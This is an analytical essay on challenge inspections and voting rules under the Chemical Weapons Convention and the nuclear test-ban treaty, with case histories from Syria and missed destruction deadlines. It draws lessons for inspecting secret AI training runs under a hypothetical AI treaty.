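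Colonel James Covington (1991), who ran the chemical weapons negotiations branch of the US Joint Staff, describes its terms. The inspected state could spend up to six and a half days negotiating the perimeter and access to the site. It could keep inspectors out of some buildings if it offered another way to answer their concerns, and it had the final say on what they inspected. Covington adds that "anywhere, any time" had always gone beyond what the United States intended. The exemptions in the 1984 draft support his claim, but the White House directive had used almost the same phrase.

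Ten days after the proposal, a British MP asked whether the government still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The minister, Douglas Hogg, replied only that intrusive challenge inspections were still essential, according to Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament.

The loudest critics of the new proposal were France and Germany, American allies that wanted more intrusive inspections. China and the non-aligned states, which had been the most reluctant about challenge inspections, supported it because a long wait with limited access suited them.

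Negotiators finished the text in 1992. In the last stage, the chairman of the talks held consultations on challenge inspections and also on the Council's size, membership and voting, according to a report of the Conference on Disarmament. It made sense for one person to handle both, because a blocking vote is only as fair as the body that casts it. The outcome was roughly this:

| States | What they gave up | What they got |
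|---|---|---|
| United States | The five-member panel and some of the delay it had proposed | Time to protect secrets, managed access and an exception for constitutional limits on searches |
| Soviet Union and its allies | The right to refuse | Inspections of private as well as government sites |
| France and Germany | Quick and full access | A duty to give some access inside the requested perimeter |
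| China and the non-aligned states | A Council decision on disputed access | The Council's power to stop abusive requests and to review them afterwards |

The wait before access was part of the compromise. The 1989 draft allowed 24 hours to argue about alternatives. The 1991 proposal allowed up to 156 hours of negotiation, and the final text allows 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival and access. Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer at Kyoto University, adds the 12 hours' notice for a total of five days. In his chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), he attributes the wait and managed access to a balance between verification and the protection of secrets. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against ratification, credits the end of "any time, anywhere" inspections and Bush's promise not to retaliate in kind with speeding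 up the talks.

States thus gave up most of their power to stop an inspection and got several days to prepare for it. An AI treaty with the same blocking vote but access within a few hours would take away that power without giving states the time to prepare, and governments may well refuse it. The five-day delay also did fairly little to weaken chemical weapons inspections because, as Asada notes, experts expect to find traces of the weapons in equipment even after thorough cleaning. The same delay would do far more to weaken inspections of a training run that could be over in three days.

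### The test-ban treaty's approval vote

The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force, because some of the states that must ratify it have not done so. Its Executive Council therefore doesn't exist yet, and nobody has tried its rules on a real request.

The Council would have 51 members. Article IV requires at least 30 of them to approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). If they do not, preparations stop and the request lapses. The threshold looks like a compromise, since it is halfway between a simple majority of the Council (26) and the two-thirds majority required for most matters of substance (34).

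The later steps have deadlines too, and the voting rule changes along the way:

| Step | Time limit | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected state explains itself | 72 hours after the Director-General asks | None |
| Council approves the inspection | 96 hours after the request | 30 in favour |
| Inspectors reach the point of entry | 6 days after the request | None |
| Inspectors send a progress report | 25 days after approval | None |
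| Inspection continues after that report | 72 hours for the Council to object | Continues unless 26 vote to stop |
| Inspectors drill for evidence | 72 hours after they propose it | 26 in favour |
| Inspection runs past 60 days, by up to 70 more | 72 hours after inspectors ask | 26 in favour |
| Inspection ends early, if inspectors recommend it | 72 hours for the Council to object | Ends unless 34 vote to go on |

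An inspection under the test-ban treaty can last 130 days, compared with 84 hours under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectors may have to find the site of an underground explosion and drill into it, which takes far longer than searching a factory.

The test-ban treaty is faster than the Convention in two respects. A state that receives a clarification request must answer within 48 hours instead of 10 days, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the inspection request, whereas the Convention sets no maximum. The Secretariat starts preparing as soon as the request is in order, so it can use some of the four days before the vote. But because the six days run from the request, inspectors have only 48 hours left to reach the country if the Council takes all of its 96 hours to vote.

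The test-ban treaty also gives the suspected state more warning than the Convention's 12 hours. The Director-General must send it the request within six hours and immediately ask for an explanation. This is a reasonable way to clear up a misunderstanding, and the accusing state can withdraw its request if the explanation satisfies it. But under an AI treaty, the same procedure would give someone with an illegal model several days to move the files.

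Neither treaty sets a deadline for a finding. The test-ban Council must review the inspectors' report and address concerns about compliance, but it has no time limit for doing so.

### How many states can stop an inspection

The thresholds of 31 and 30 votes look almost the same, but they do opposite things.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
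| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to approve it |
| Members who can stop it together | 31 | 22 |
| The same, if accuser and accused both hold seats | 31 of the other 39 | 20 of the other 49 |
| Effect of abstaining or staying away | Helps the inspection | Hurts the inspection |
| Result if nobody votes | Inspection goes ahead | Request fails |

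The most important difference is that an inspection under the Convention could go ahead with 30 members voting against it and none for it, while a request under the test-ban treaty could fail with 29 votes in favour and none against.

Both treaties bar the accuser and the accused from voting but still base the required majority on the full Council. This makes an inspection harder to stop under the Convention but easier to stop under the test-ban treaty, where the accuser would otherwise certainly have voted yes.

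The short deadline strengthens the Convention's rule. In the fictional case that Tucker's workshop discussed, the United States submits a request at 7:45 in the morning. The Council meets at one in the afternoon and has until 7:45 that evening to stop the inspection. Opponents have less than seven hours of meeting time to gather 31 votes, and they fail. If the Council instead had to approve the inspection, the same deadline would work against its supporters.

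The rules also change what the Council argues about. Asada calls the Convention's version a "red light" formula and expects the debate to focus on whether the request is frivolous or abusive. The request's opponents have to make the case against it. Under an approval vote, the accuser has to persuade 30 governments, which may mean showing them intelligence it would rather keep secret.

The test-ban treaty reduces that difficulty with a worldwide network of stations that detect seismic waves, sound and radioactive material. Every member can see the data and base a request on them alone. An AI treaty with an approval vote would need something comparable, perhaps reports from registered data centres. Otherwise the council would often have to choose between one government's secret evidence and another's denial.

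### Abuse and allies

One argument for an approval vote is that inspections can do harm. An inspector in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, and a rival government could request inspections to find out. An AI treaty's members would have more to lose than the owners of a chemical plant, because inspectors would need to learn something about what the computers had been doing. An inspection approved by 30 votes would also be harder to dismiss as harassment by one rival.

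A blocking vote is weak protection against this. The Western group holds ten of the 41 seats on the OPCW's Council. If one of its members accuses a Council member from outside the group, the other nine can guarantee an inspection by not voting to block it. Asia can do the same only while it holds the rotating seat, which raises its total from nine to ten. The other regional groups never have enough seats, and their governments could reasonably find that unfair.

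Supporters of the blocking vote can reply that states have other reasons not to abuse inspection requests. The target can demand an inspection in return, which Bernauer says many observers considered the strongest deterrent, and a state that makes baseless requests will find it harder to get cooperation on other things. Penalties can also help. The test-ban treaty, as published by its organisation, the CTBTO, lets the Council suspend a state's right to request inspections and its right to sit on the Council if the Council rejects its request as frivolous or abusive. An AI treaty could impose such penalties after an inspection, without slowing it down.

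The case for the blocking vote is that the result of an approval vote depends more on a state's political influence than on whether the suspicion is sound. A powerful state can prevent approval in the test-ban Council if 22 members abstain to avoid annoying it, even if they are not loyal allies. Delegations made much the same complaint about the American panel in the 1980s. The states most likely to run very large training runs in secret are also among those that other states would find riskiest to offend.

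Even an obstructed inspection can produce some evidence, because the inspectors can report that they were refused entry. If the council doesn't approve the request, there is only the vote to report. Defenders of the approval vote could still argue, with some truth, that inspectors with weak political support won't achieve much, since a powerful state can obstruct them at the gate.

On balance, the blocking vote looks better for getting inspectors to a suspected training site, because a mistaken refusal may let the training run finish, while a mistaken inspection wastes money and perhaps exposes some secrets. The case for prior approval would be much stronger if inspectors had to examine a company's training code to learn anything useful.

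### What happens if the council does nothing

A deadline speeds up a council's decision only if the treaty sets a default outcome for a missed deadline, and that default determines who benefits from delay.

Opponents have to act quickly under the 12-hour rule because the inspection goes ahead by default, but they can wait under the 96-hour rule because the default is no inspection. The 96-hour deadline still produces a quick answer, but the answer may be no, and the deadline can even hurt the accuser. A government that has 29 votes at hour 96 can't spend another day looking for one more. Its request fails, and it presumably has to file a new one and start the clock again. In the earlier illustration, the largest cluster reached the training limit in about three days, before the first vote was due.

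The "last word" dispute of the 1980s shows what happens when a deadline has no default. Everyone could accept 24 hours for agreeing on alternatives to full access, but they disagreed about what should happen if that time ran out without agreement. The three answers would have given the power to the accuser, the inspectors or the Council, respectively.

A treaty doesn't need the same default at every step. The test-ban treaty makes it hard to start an inspection and fairly hard to end one. Suppose 30 members approve an inspection and the other 21 oppose it. After the progress report, the opponents need 26 votes to end it, so five supporters would have to change sides. But drilling is more intrusive and needs a new vote in favour.

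An AI treaty could instead let orders to preserve records and entry to count chips go ahead unless the council blocked them, and require the council's approval for reading training code or examining a model. If the council deadlocked over approval, inspectors would still carry on with the measures that didn't need it.

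## No request since 1997: readiness, practice inspections and reasons for non-use

No member has requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use since the Convention took effect in 1997, despite all the argument about how to stop abusive requests for challenge inspections. The Director-General confirmed this in July 2025 in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

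There is no public sign of a request after that note, and a request would be hard to keep secret because it goes to all 41 Council members. The experts at Tucker's 2002 workshop expected anything the Council received to leak.

In the most recent case, the United States accused Sudan's government in May 2025 of using chemical weapons. No request had followed by the time of the Director-General's note in July. In March 2026 Britain was still pressing Sudan to release the results of its own investigation, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, which suggests that international inspectors had not reported by then.

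No state has requested a challenge inspection since 1997, so the deadlines for one have never sped up a finding or been tested in a real dispute. The only evidence on whether inspectors and governments could meet the deadlines comes from exercises.

### Practice inspections

By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had run trial challenge inspections, some with OPCW staff taking part. Tucker considers the trials useful but limited, because the teams had only about ten people and a large military or industrial site could need many more.

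A main purpose of the British trials was to work out how to protect military and intelligence secrets while letting inspectors in. One lesson was that inspectors became suspicious and felt they were being led when the hosts were too helpful. In one British exercise, the person playing the accusing state's observer had a list of intelligence to collect, so the hosts confined the observer to a small room. The observer then called a press conference and accused the hosts of concealing essential information.

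Other trials ran into more practical problems:

- At a commercial chemical plant, the shift changed during the inspection and dozens of vehicles left the site. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and on large trucks carrying drums.
- In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 percent of what they heard.
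- At American military sites, the hosts tended to make the opening briefing as uninformative as possible.

Tucker does not report whether these trials kept to the treaty's hours.

The OPCW has also run its own field exercises. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2011) reported that the sixth sent 25 inspectors to a chemical facility in Thailand, after earlier exercises in Brazil, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. It ran from 31 October to 4 November 2011, five days at most, so it cannot have tested the full eight-day timetable.

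Practice has been patchy recently. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2024) reports that the Secretariat held no exercises for challenge inspections or investigations of alleged use in the year to May 2024. The following year, 16 people attended a workshop on the two procedures, and 13 inspectors practised scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia.

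The most detailed account of how the hours might go is the fictional case at Tucker's workshop, in which the United States suspects a state-owned chemical complex. The Secretariat cannot find a charter plane or enough seats on one commercial flight, so it sends four inspectors ahead of the other 26. Counting from the arrival of those four:

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The advance team lands, about 33 hours after the request |
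| 28 | The rest of the team has landed and the state has finished checking the equipment |
| 33 | The team reaches the site, three hours inside the limit |
| 108 | The state gives access, using all the time it has |
| 192 | The inspection ends |

The suspected state meets every deadline but tells the workers to stay at home, so the inspectors find one manager and several locked buildings whose keys are hard to locate. It lets them into five of a research laboratory's 15 rooms, which they must pick at random by room number, and all five are empty. Random selection makes sense for a row of identical storage bunkers but not for a laboratory where each room may have a different use, and some of the workshop's participants thought the team should have refused it. The state also refuses to let the inspectors sample some drums of waste. They find no listed chemicals and go home with several unresolved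 questions.

This is evidence of what experienced people expected, not of what would happen, but their estimates for laboratory work are fairly concrete. The Secretariat thought a team could collect and analyse five to seven samples on site. Setting up the laboratory takes four to six hours. To be confident of having results when they leave, inspectors need to take the samples at least 48 hours before the 84-hour inspection ends, which leaves only the first 36 hours for sampling. Software that protects commercial secrets can also limit a result to whether one of the most tightly controlled chemicals is present, without naming it.

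At that time, the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, and inspection teams could not hire outsiders. Inspectors might look at a hard disk, but only as far as their own skills allowed. An AI treaty would need forensic computing experts on its permanent staff before the first request.

### Gaps in readiness

The Director-General insists that the Secretariat is ready. It has a store of equipment near The Hague, a centre that can support a team around the clock, and a new Office of Special Missions for work outside routine inspections. The weaker part is what member states are supposed to arrange in advance. The OPCW warns that these gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly, and most of them hardly changed between 2024 and 2025:

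| Arrangement | States with it, May 2024 | States with it, May 2025 | What is at risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas for inspectors, or no visa needed | 147 (76%) | 144 (75%) | Arrival in the "minimum time possible", with as little as 12 hours' notice |
| Permanent clearance for the OPCW's aircraft | 22 | 51 | Arrival in the "minimum time possible" |
| Designated point of entry | 143 | 142 | The limits of 12, 24, 36 and 108 hours, which all run from arrival there |
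| Radio frequencies, or a quick way to get them | 84 | 86 | Exit monitoring and the 84 hours on site |

The visa figures include states that have only promised to issue visas. Another 29 states issue visas that last a year or less, and 20 have not replied or have sent incomplete information. If one of these states is the target, the Secretariat may have to apply for visas as soon as it receives an inspection request. An embassy that receives visa applications from chemical weapons inspectors will probably guess why, so its government could have days to prepare instead of 12 hours.

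Fifty-one states have not designated a point of entry. Any of them could stall by disputing the accuser's choice of one before any of its own deadlines had started.

Aircraft clearance is the one clear improvement. Besides the 51 states with permanent clearance numbers, 15 renew theirs every year and 28 have explained how they would speed up a request. About 99 have nothing on record. In Tucker's fictional case, late flights leave the site without independent monitoring for longer, because the state insists that the whole team arrive before anyone sets off for the site. Access still comes at hour 108, since the clock starts when the advance team arrives.

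The OPCW has no record of usable radio frequencies for 107 states. Inspectors need radios to coordinate between the gates and the inside of the site. If they have to negotiate frequencies after landing, they may start monitoring late or lose part of the 84-hour inspection period.

The limit on staff service is a slower problem. Inspectors can normally stay for seven years, so those who practised in Thailand in 2011 should have left by the end of 2018 unless the OPCW rehired them. Their successors have had no real challenge inspection to learn from. An inexperienced team would probably waste some of the 84 hours, and might struggle to write a good preliminary report within 72 hours of returning. Members have relaxed the rule somewhat. In November 2024 the Conference authorised the Director-General to rehire former inspectors, and in March 2025 the Council allowed second seven-year terms in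 other posts in exceptional cases.

The published figures are only totals, so they do not show whether the states with gaps include any that others suspect. A small country that has never thought about chemical weapons could probably fix most of its gaps with little effort. But because so many innocent states have gaps, a violator could deliberately leave its own open without attracting attention. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring each state to arrange visas, entry points and communications for inspectors before it can vote.

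### The 2026 budget crisis

Money is now a more urgent problem. On 23 November 2026, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million. This was largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution for the year, according to the Reuters report *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has also stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

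Dallafior said she had ordered every part of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December while it took stock and reconsidered its plans for 2027. Only payment of the overdue money, about €20 million, could prevent the pause, according to *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

The Convention has no exception for a shortage of money, so the Secretariat would still have to carry out a challenge inspection if a state demanded one. But participants at the 2002 workshop noted that the budget had no separate line for these inspections, and that paying for one would mean cutting routine inspections. They thought members would have to find the money. A Director-General who concludes that the Secretariat can no longer act on requests in time may ask the Council to improve the situation, but the Council has no deadline for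 doing so.

The main risk of the funding shortage is that the team leaves late, since the "minimum time possible" gets longer if the Secretariat has to raise money for a plane. The shortage is also rather awkward politically, because the government that did most to put challenge inspections on the agenda in 1984 is now the main reason the OPCW could have trouble paying for one.

### Accusations without requests

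Non-use needs explaining because governments have accused other members of violating the convention and then not asked for an inspection.

In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of still producing chemical weapons and holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agents. Iran denied it. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the senior American official for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that challenge inspections might in some cases be the best way to settle such concerns. The United States never requested one in Iran.

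Cuba accused the United States of breaching the Convention at its naval base in Guantanamo Bay. Cuba did not demand an inspection, although its right to do so seems to cover the base, since the United States controls it.

There is also a published argument for a request that nobody made. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites in Syria, a week after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. One was the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that they should have sent inspectors to Barzah instead, and that it was not too late to do so afterwards. Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, makes three main points:

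- Routine inspections at Barzah had been weak. The OPCW gave Syria ten days' notice of the first one, in January 2017, and Syria then postponed it, so the inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the notice. They did not see every area.
- A challenge inspection would have let the United States send an observer and would have required a record of the vehicles leaving the site.
- The Council would not have blocked the request, because at least twelve of its members, including the United States, had backed the missile strikes.

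The third point is right, since blocking takes 31 votes out of 41. The argument about vehicles is weaker, because Syria could have moved evidence before the monitoring began. Greengarden also admits that Syria might have refused to let the inspectors in, and thinks this would have permanently damaged the procedure. But a refusal would have given other governments something more definite to respond to than they had without a request.

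### Testing the usual explanations

Governments seldom explain why they did not do something, so the best available test is to see which explanation fits which case.

Tucker suggested that the United States did not request an inspection of Iran because it wanted to avoid exposing intelligence, which is plausible. A public accusation can stay vague, but a request leads inspectors to a particular building, which helps the target work out who or what revealed it. The accuser can keep its sources from the Council, but inspectors need fairly precise information to use their time well, so withholding that information makes the inspection less effective.

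This explanation fits Syria less well. Greengarden points out that victims had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks, which an accuser could cite without revealing any intelligence. A video of an attack doesn't show where the government makes or stores the weapons, but the United States and its allies had already shown that they suspected Barzah by firing 76 missiles at it. Paul Walker, of the environmental group Green Cross, asked why they hadn't requested an inspection if they knew enough to bomb the site. One possible answer is that they could bomb it without briefing inspectors on where to look. The need to protect intelligence hardly explains the Cuban case, since everyone knew where the base was.

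A more general worry is that an inspection that finds nothing helps the accuser's rival. Laura Holgate, who worked on weapons of mass destruction in the Obama administration, said that if OPCW teams sent to Syria found nothing, Russia could use the result to discredit the organisation. At Barzah, the two inspections before the strikes had found no listed chemicals and no activity that broke the treaty. A third inspection with the same result would probably have made the strikes harder to defend.

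The experts at Tucker's workshop thought clear proof was unlikely. A violator would rather refuse entry than let inspectors find filled shells, because a refusal does less political damage. They advised accusers to say from the start that failure to find proof does not clear the suspect. The advice is sound, but the suspect's allies seem unlikely to agree.

Later discoveries in Syria show why one clean site doesn't prove that a country has no hidden weapons. In May 2026 the OPCW reported dozens of undeclared chemical weapons there, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). SNHR reports that in June the new government declared sites, materials and munitions that the Assad government had left out of its declaration. These discoveries don't show that the inspectors at Barzah missed anything, since the weapons could have been somewhere else. An accuser under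 an AI treaty would face a greater risk of a clean result, because a model is much easier to move than a chemical stockpile.

Retaliation matters most to states with many sensitive sites. The United States would presumably prefer not to admit inspectors to its military laboratories in return for an inspection elsewhere. Greengarden suggests that several states should make a request together, so that none of them becomes the obvious target, and expects the Council to block any retaliatory Syrian request as frivolous. That expectation is mistaken, because the twelve friendly members Greengarden counts are enough to protect an American request but far too few to block a Syrian one.

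Retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because many members with no weapons laboratories and little to hide have not requested a challenge inspection either. They may lack the intelligence to know where to look, or they may depend on the state they would have to accuse.

Of the possible reasons for non-use, the availability of easier alternatives has the most direct evidence, because governments have used them repeatedly. In the past decade the Secretariat has carried out special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom over the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals, acting under other provisions of the Convention or decisions by its members. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent Russia a joint clarification request through the Council. Russia replied in eight days, and France followed up in May, according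 to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

These alternatives cause less political friction. Tucker's participants thought many countries would take an inspection request without private talks beforehand as a "slap in the face". Russia, China and Iran have gone further and argued that an accuser must exhaust all consultations first. The European Union disagrees, and has the better case, because the negotiators changed the text on whether states must first try to clarify doubts from "shall" to "should, whenever possible", and explicitly preserved the right to request an inspection. But even an optional consultation gives a violator warning and a chance to remove evidence.

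None of these alternatives gets inspectors into a suspect's building without the suspect's consent, so they are substitutes only in some cases. After a nerve agent attack, the evidence is where the victims are, and the country that was attacked can invite experts in. With a hidden factory or a hidden training run, nobody outside the site has a sample to send to a laboratory.

Fear of a clean result and the availability of easier options therefore seem to be the main reasons why no one has made a request. Another reason gets stronger with time. By 2002 there had been hundreds of routine inspections but no challenge inspection, so the first request would look like an extraordinary accusation and people would expect it to expose something dramatic. The workshop's participants thought one or two requests a year would be healthy, but they disagreed about how to reach that number, since a request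 made only to test the system could do as much harm as no request. The members of an AI treaty might do better to agree on a few mutual inspections in the first year, so that the first one isn't taken as an insult.

### Could an unused right still deter?

In *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, Gade (2013), who was a chief inspector at the OPCW for nearly a decade, credits members' mutual trust for the lack of requests. But Gade begins the article by acknowledging that some members had violated the Convention, and the United States plainly did not trust Iran.

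Deterrence is a more serious argument. A government thinking of building a secret weapons plant has to consider that inspectors could arrive with 12 hours' notice. Even a small chance of this might persuade it not to build the plant, or to build a smaller and less useful one. The right to request an inspection would then be working even though no one had used it. The British trials show that at least one government took the possibility of an inspection seriously enough to rehearse.

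Greengarden replies that the threat deters only if states show they are willing to carry it out. Tucker reports similar concerns among officials and analysts in 2002, after only five years without a request. The Assad government's undeclared weapons show that the right failed to deter at least one member.

Non-use fits both views, so evidence has to come from elsewhere. Some kinds would be more useful than others:

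- **The records and officials of a government that cheated.** Syria's new government is cooperating with the OPCW. If Assad's officials moved, split up or disguised their work because they feared a challenge inspection, there may be documents or witnesses to show it. If nobody ever discussed one, that would be strong evidence against deterrence.
- **What other states do after the first request.** A sudden rush to correct old declarations would suggest that they had been relying on nobody ever asking.
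- **The form of secret programmes.** Fear of inspectors should favour small, scattered sites over large permanent ones. So should fear of satellites and air strikes, unfortunately, which makes this hard to interpret.
- **The number of serious accusations.** In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the Director-General called the growing number of alleged chemical attacks worldwide a matter of "great concern". That looks bad for deterrence, but the allegations are about the use of weapons, while challenge inspections are mainly meant to uncover secret production and storage.

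The Syrian evidence is probably the best anyone will get soon, but it may not last, because officials leave or die and files disappear. The OPCW should ask about challenge inspections while it still has access to the officials and files.

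## Fixed dates that states missed: stockpile destruction and Syria

No state has had to meet the deadlines for a challenge inspection, but members have missed other deadlines under the Convention. The United States and Russia finished destroying their stockpiles years after the treaty's deadline, and Syria ignored a 90-day demand from the Council. Syria lost its voting rights, but the United States and Russia were not penalized.

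### The last day for destroying the stockpiles

Article IV gave the original members 10 years to destroy their chemical weapons, until 29 April 2007. A state that expected to be late had until April 2006 to ask for more time. The Conference could then extend the deadline, but not past 29 April 2012, 15 years after the treaty took effect.

None of the states that had declared weapons met the 2007 deadline, according to *The CWC at 25*, a history of the treaty. Albania, which had only 16 tons, told the Council two days before the deadline that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It finished that July. It had never asked for an extension, so it technically broke the treaty, as *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) points out. South Korea and India got extensions and finished within them, in July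 2008 and March 2009.

Three other states got the full five extra years and still could not finish:

| State | Declared stockpile | Destroyed by the end of 2011 | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 28,000 tons | 90% | July 2023 |
| Russia | about 40,000 tons | 60% | September 2017 |
| Libya | about 1,400 tons | about 40% | late 2017 |

Libya had the strongest excuse for missing its deadline. A heating unit at its disposal plant failed in February 2011, civil war began that year, and UN sanctions stopped Libya from importing parts. Russia relied partly on foreign money. In 2002 the G8 countries had promised up to $20 billion for this and other disarmament work. The United States had to develop alternatives to incineration for its last two sites, in Colorado and Kentucky, after local people objected to burning the weapons.

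### An arrangement instead of a finding

By 2011 it was obvious that all three would miss the final date. An amendment could have moved the date, but a single vote against it would have defeated it, and Iran would very probably have cast that vote. The Council could also have begun the suspension process under Article XII, but it did not consider that viable.

On 1 December 2011 the Conference instead told the late states to work out the earliest date they could finish. In return they had to report on their progress and receive visits from Council representatives. Iran cast the only vote against the decision. It wanted the text to declare the states non-compliant, report them to the United Nations and set a short time limit for destroying the remaining weapons. The United States had already said it would be late, which Iran called "a clear-cut case of non-compliance".

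Iran was right about the law, since the treaty allows no date after April 2012. But the decision contained no finding or penalty. The 2014 article calls the arrangement an informal non-compliance procedure, which tries to return a state to compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. The United States destroyed its last declared weapons more than 11 years after the final deadline. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* records that the OPCW had then overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile in the world.

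The lenient approach was probably correct. Inspectors were watching the destruction, and a formal finding would not have sped up destruction at a plant in Kentucky. Libya got the same terms and nobody punished Albania, so American and Russian power alone does not explain the leniency. But the leniency turned the strictest date in the treaty into a target that each late state set for itself.

Article XII was also a technical obstacle to punishing any state. It allows suspension only after a state misses a "specified time" set by the Council. A date in the treaty itself does not count, and the Council never set one for the United States, Russia or Libya.

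An AI treaty could run into the same problem if it set a fixed date for states to register their data centres or dismantle surplus ones. Some governments would miss the date for mundane reasons. The treaty should include a procedure for honest delays from the start, so that accepting them doesn't become an argument for tolerating a secret training run.

### From Ltamenah to the suspension: 1,489 days

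On 24 March 2017, an aircraft dropped a sarin bomb on Ltamenah, an opposition-held town in Syria's Hama province. A chlorine cylinder hit the town's hospital the next day, and a second sarin attack followed on 30 March. The Conference suspended Syria's rights on 21 April 2021, 1,489 days after the first attack.

No state had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use, so the deadlines for those procedures never applied. The case went through a series of bodies that members had created for Syria:

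| Interval | Days | What took the time | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack to the end of the joint UN–OPCW investigation (17 November 2017) | 238 | Establishing that chemical attacks had happened | None for a result |
| To the vote for an attribution team (27 June 2018) | 222 | No body had the authority to name the attacker | 30 days to hold a special session, once states asked for one |
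| To the team's report (8 April 2020) | 651 | Setting up the team, then investigating | None |
| To the Council's decision (9 July 2020) | 92 | The Council's calendar | None |
| To the end of Syria's time to comply (7 October 2020) | 90 | Waiting for Syria | 90 days |
| To the suspension (21 April 2021) | 196 | The Conference's calendar | None |

The only long stretch with a fixed end was the 90 days that the Council gave Syria, about 6 percent of the total.

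The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had been investigating reported chemical attacks in Syria since 2014. Its mandate was to establish whether an attack had taken place, not who was responsible. The mission did not reach Ltamenah, which was close to the front line, so it relied on interviews and on samples that others had collected. In early November 2017, it reported on the attack of 30 March. Its report on the two earlier attacks came out on 13 June 2018, almost 15 months after they happened.

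A deadline for that report could have made the mission publish sooner, but the report would have contained less. Inspectors who cannot reach a town have to find witnesses who have left it, and a deadline does not speed up that search.

The joint UN–OPCW team that blamed the Syrian government for the Khan Shaykhun attack worked under a temporary mandate from the UN Security Council. Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the mandate, and it expired in November 2017. The first report on Ltamenah had come out only about two weeks earlier, so the team never had a realistic chance to take up that case.

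This deadline slowed the finding down. The investigators' mandate ended unless the Security Council renewed it, so the accused state's ally only had to block renewal and wait. Time limits are usually meant to make investigators work faster, but a limit on how long they have authority gives an opponent a way to stop them.

**The vote for a new team.** Britain led the effort to have the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in March 2018. At the end of May, Britain and ten other states asked for a special session of the Conference. Enough members supported the request, and the session met within the Convention's 30-day limit. On 27 June the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to give the task to the Secretariat. The deadline limited only the last month of this interval, because more than six months had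 passed before anyone asked for a session.

The 2018 decision gave the Director-General 30 days to send members a first report on how it was being carried out, as OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) recalls. It set no deadline for the investigation itself. The new Investigation and Identification Team did not begin investigating until June 2019, presumably because the Secretariat first had to find staff and money and write procedures.

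The investigation then took about nine months, which seems quite fast given that it covered three attacks and the Syrian government refused to cooperate. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian air force jets had dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, and that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinder on the hospital.

About 800 days, more than half of the whole period, passed between the first attack and the day the team started work. During that time, no one was investigating who had attacked Ltamenah. A standing team with a permanent mandate could have started as soon as the Fact-Finding Mission had something to hand over. This would have saved far more time than any plausible deadline for the team's report.

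The Council received the report in April 2020 and decided at its regular session in July. The pandemic probably slowed it down, but the Council can move much faster. In September 2013 it approved a plan for destroying Syria's declared weapons 13 days after the United States and Russia had agreed on one, and before the Convention had taken effect for Syria. It moved quickly because the two countries most likely to disagree had already settled the matter.

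The Council's July 2020 decision on Syria needed 28 votes and passed with 29 in favour, three against (Russia, China and Iran) and nine abstentions. If two supporters had abstained, the Council would have made no decision, as in 2017, and nothing further would have followed from the report. Iran opposed this finding against Syria over sarin, although in 2011 it had demanded a finding against the United States over the late destruction of its stockpile.

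Syria's 90 days ran out in October, only weeks before the next Conference. But because of the pandemic, members split the session into two parts and did not vote until the second, in April 2021. The suspension passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The Conference does not count abstentions, so 68 votes would have been enough. Under the Council's rule, the suspension would have needed 129 votes and would have failed.

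If the Convention had required the Council to decide within two weeks of the report, and the Conference within 30 days of Syria's failure to comply, the two deadlines would have saved about 244 days, or a sixth of the total. That would have been useful, but the case would still have taken almost three and a half years.

### What the 90 days achieved

OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) quotes the Council's demands. Within 90 days, Syria was to:

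- declare where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons it used at Ltamenah;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, along with its production facilities;
- resolve every outstanding question about the declaration it made when it joined the Convention.

Syria declared its chemical weapons to the OPCW in 2013 and 2014, and inspectors confirmed that the declared weapons were destroyed. If its air force was dropping sarin in 2017, the declaration must have been incomplete.

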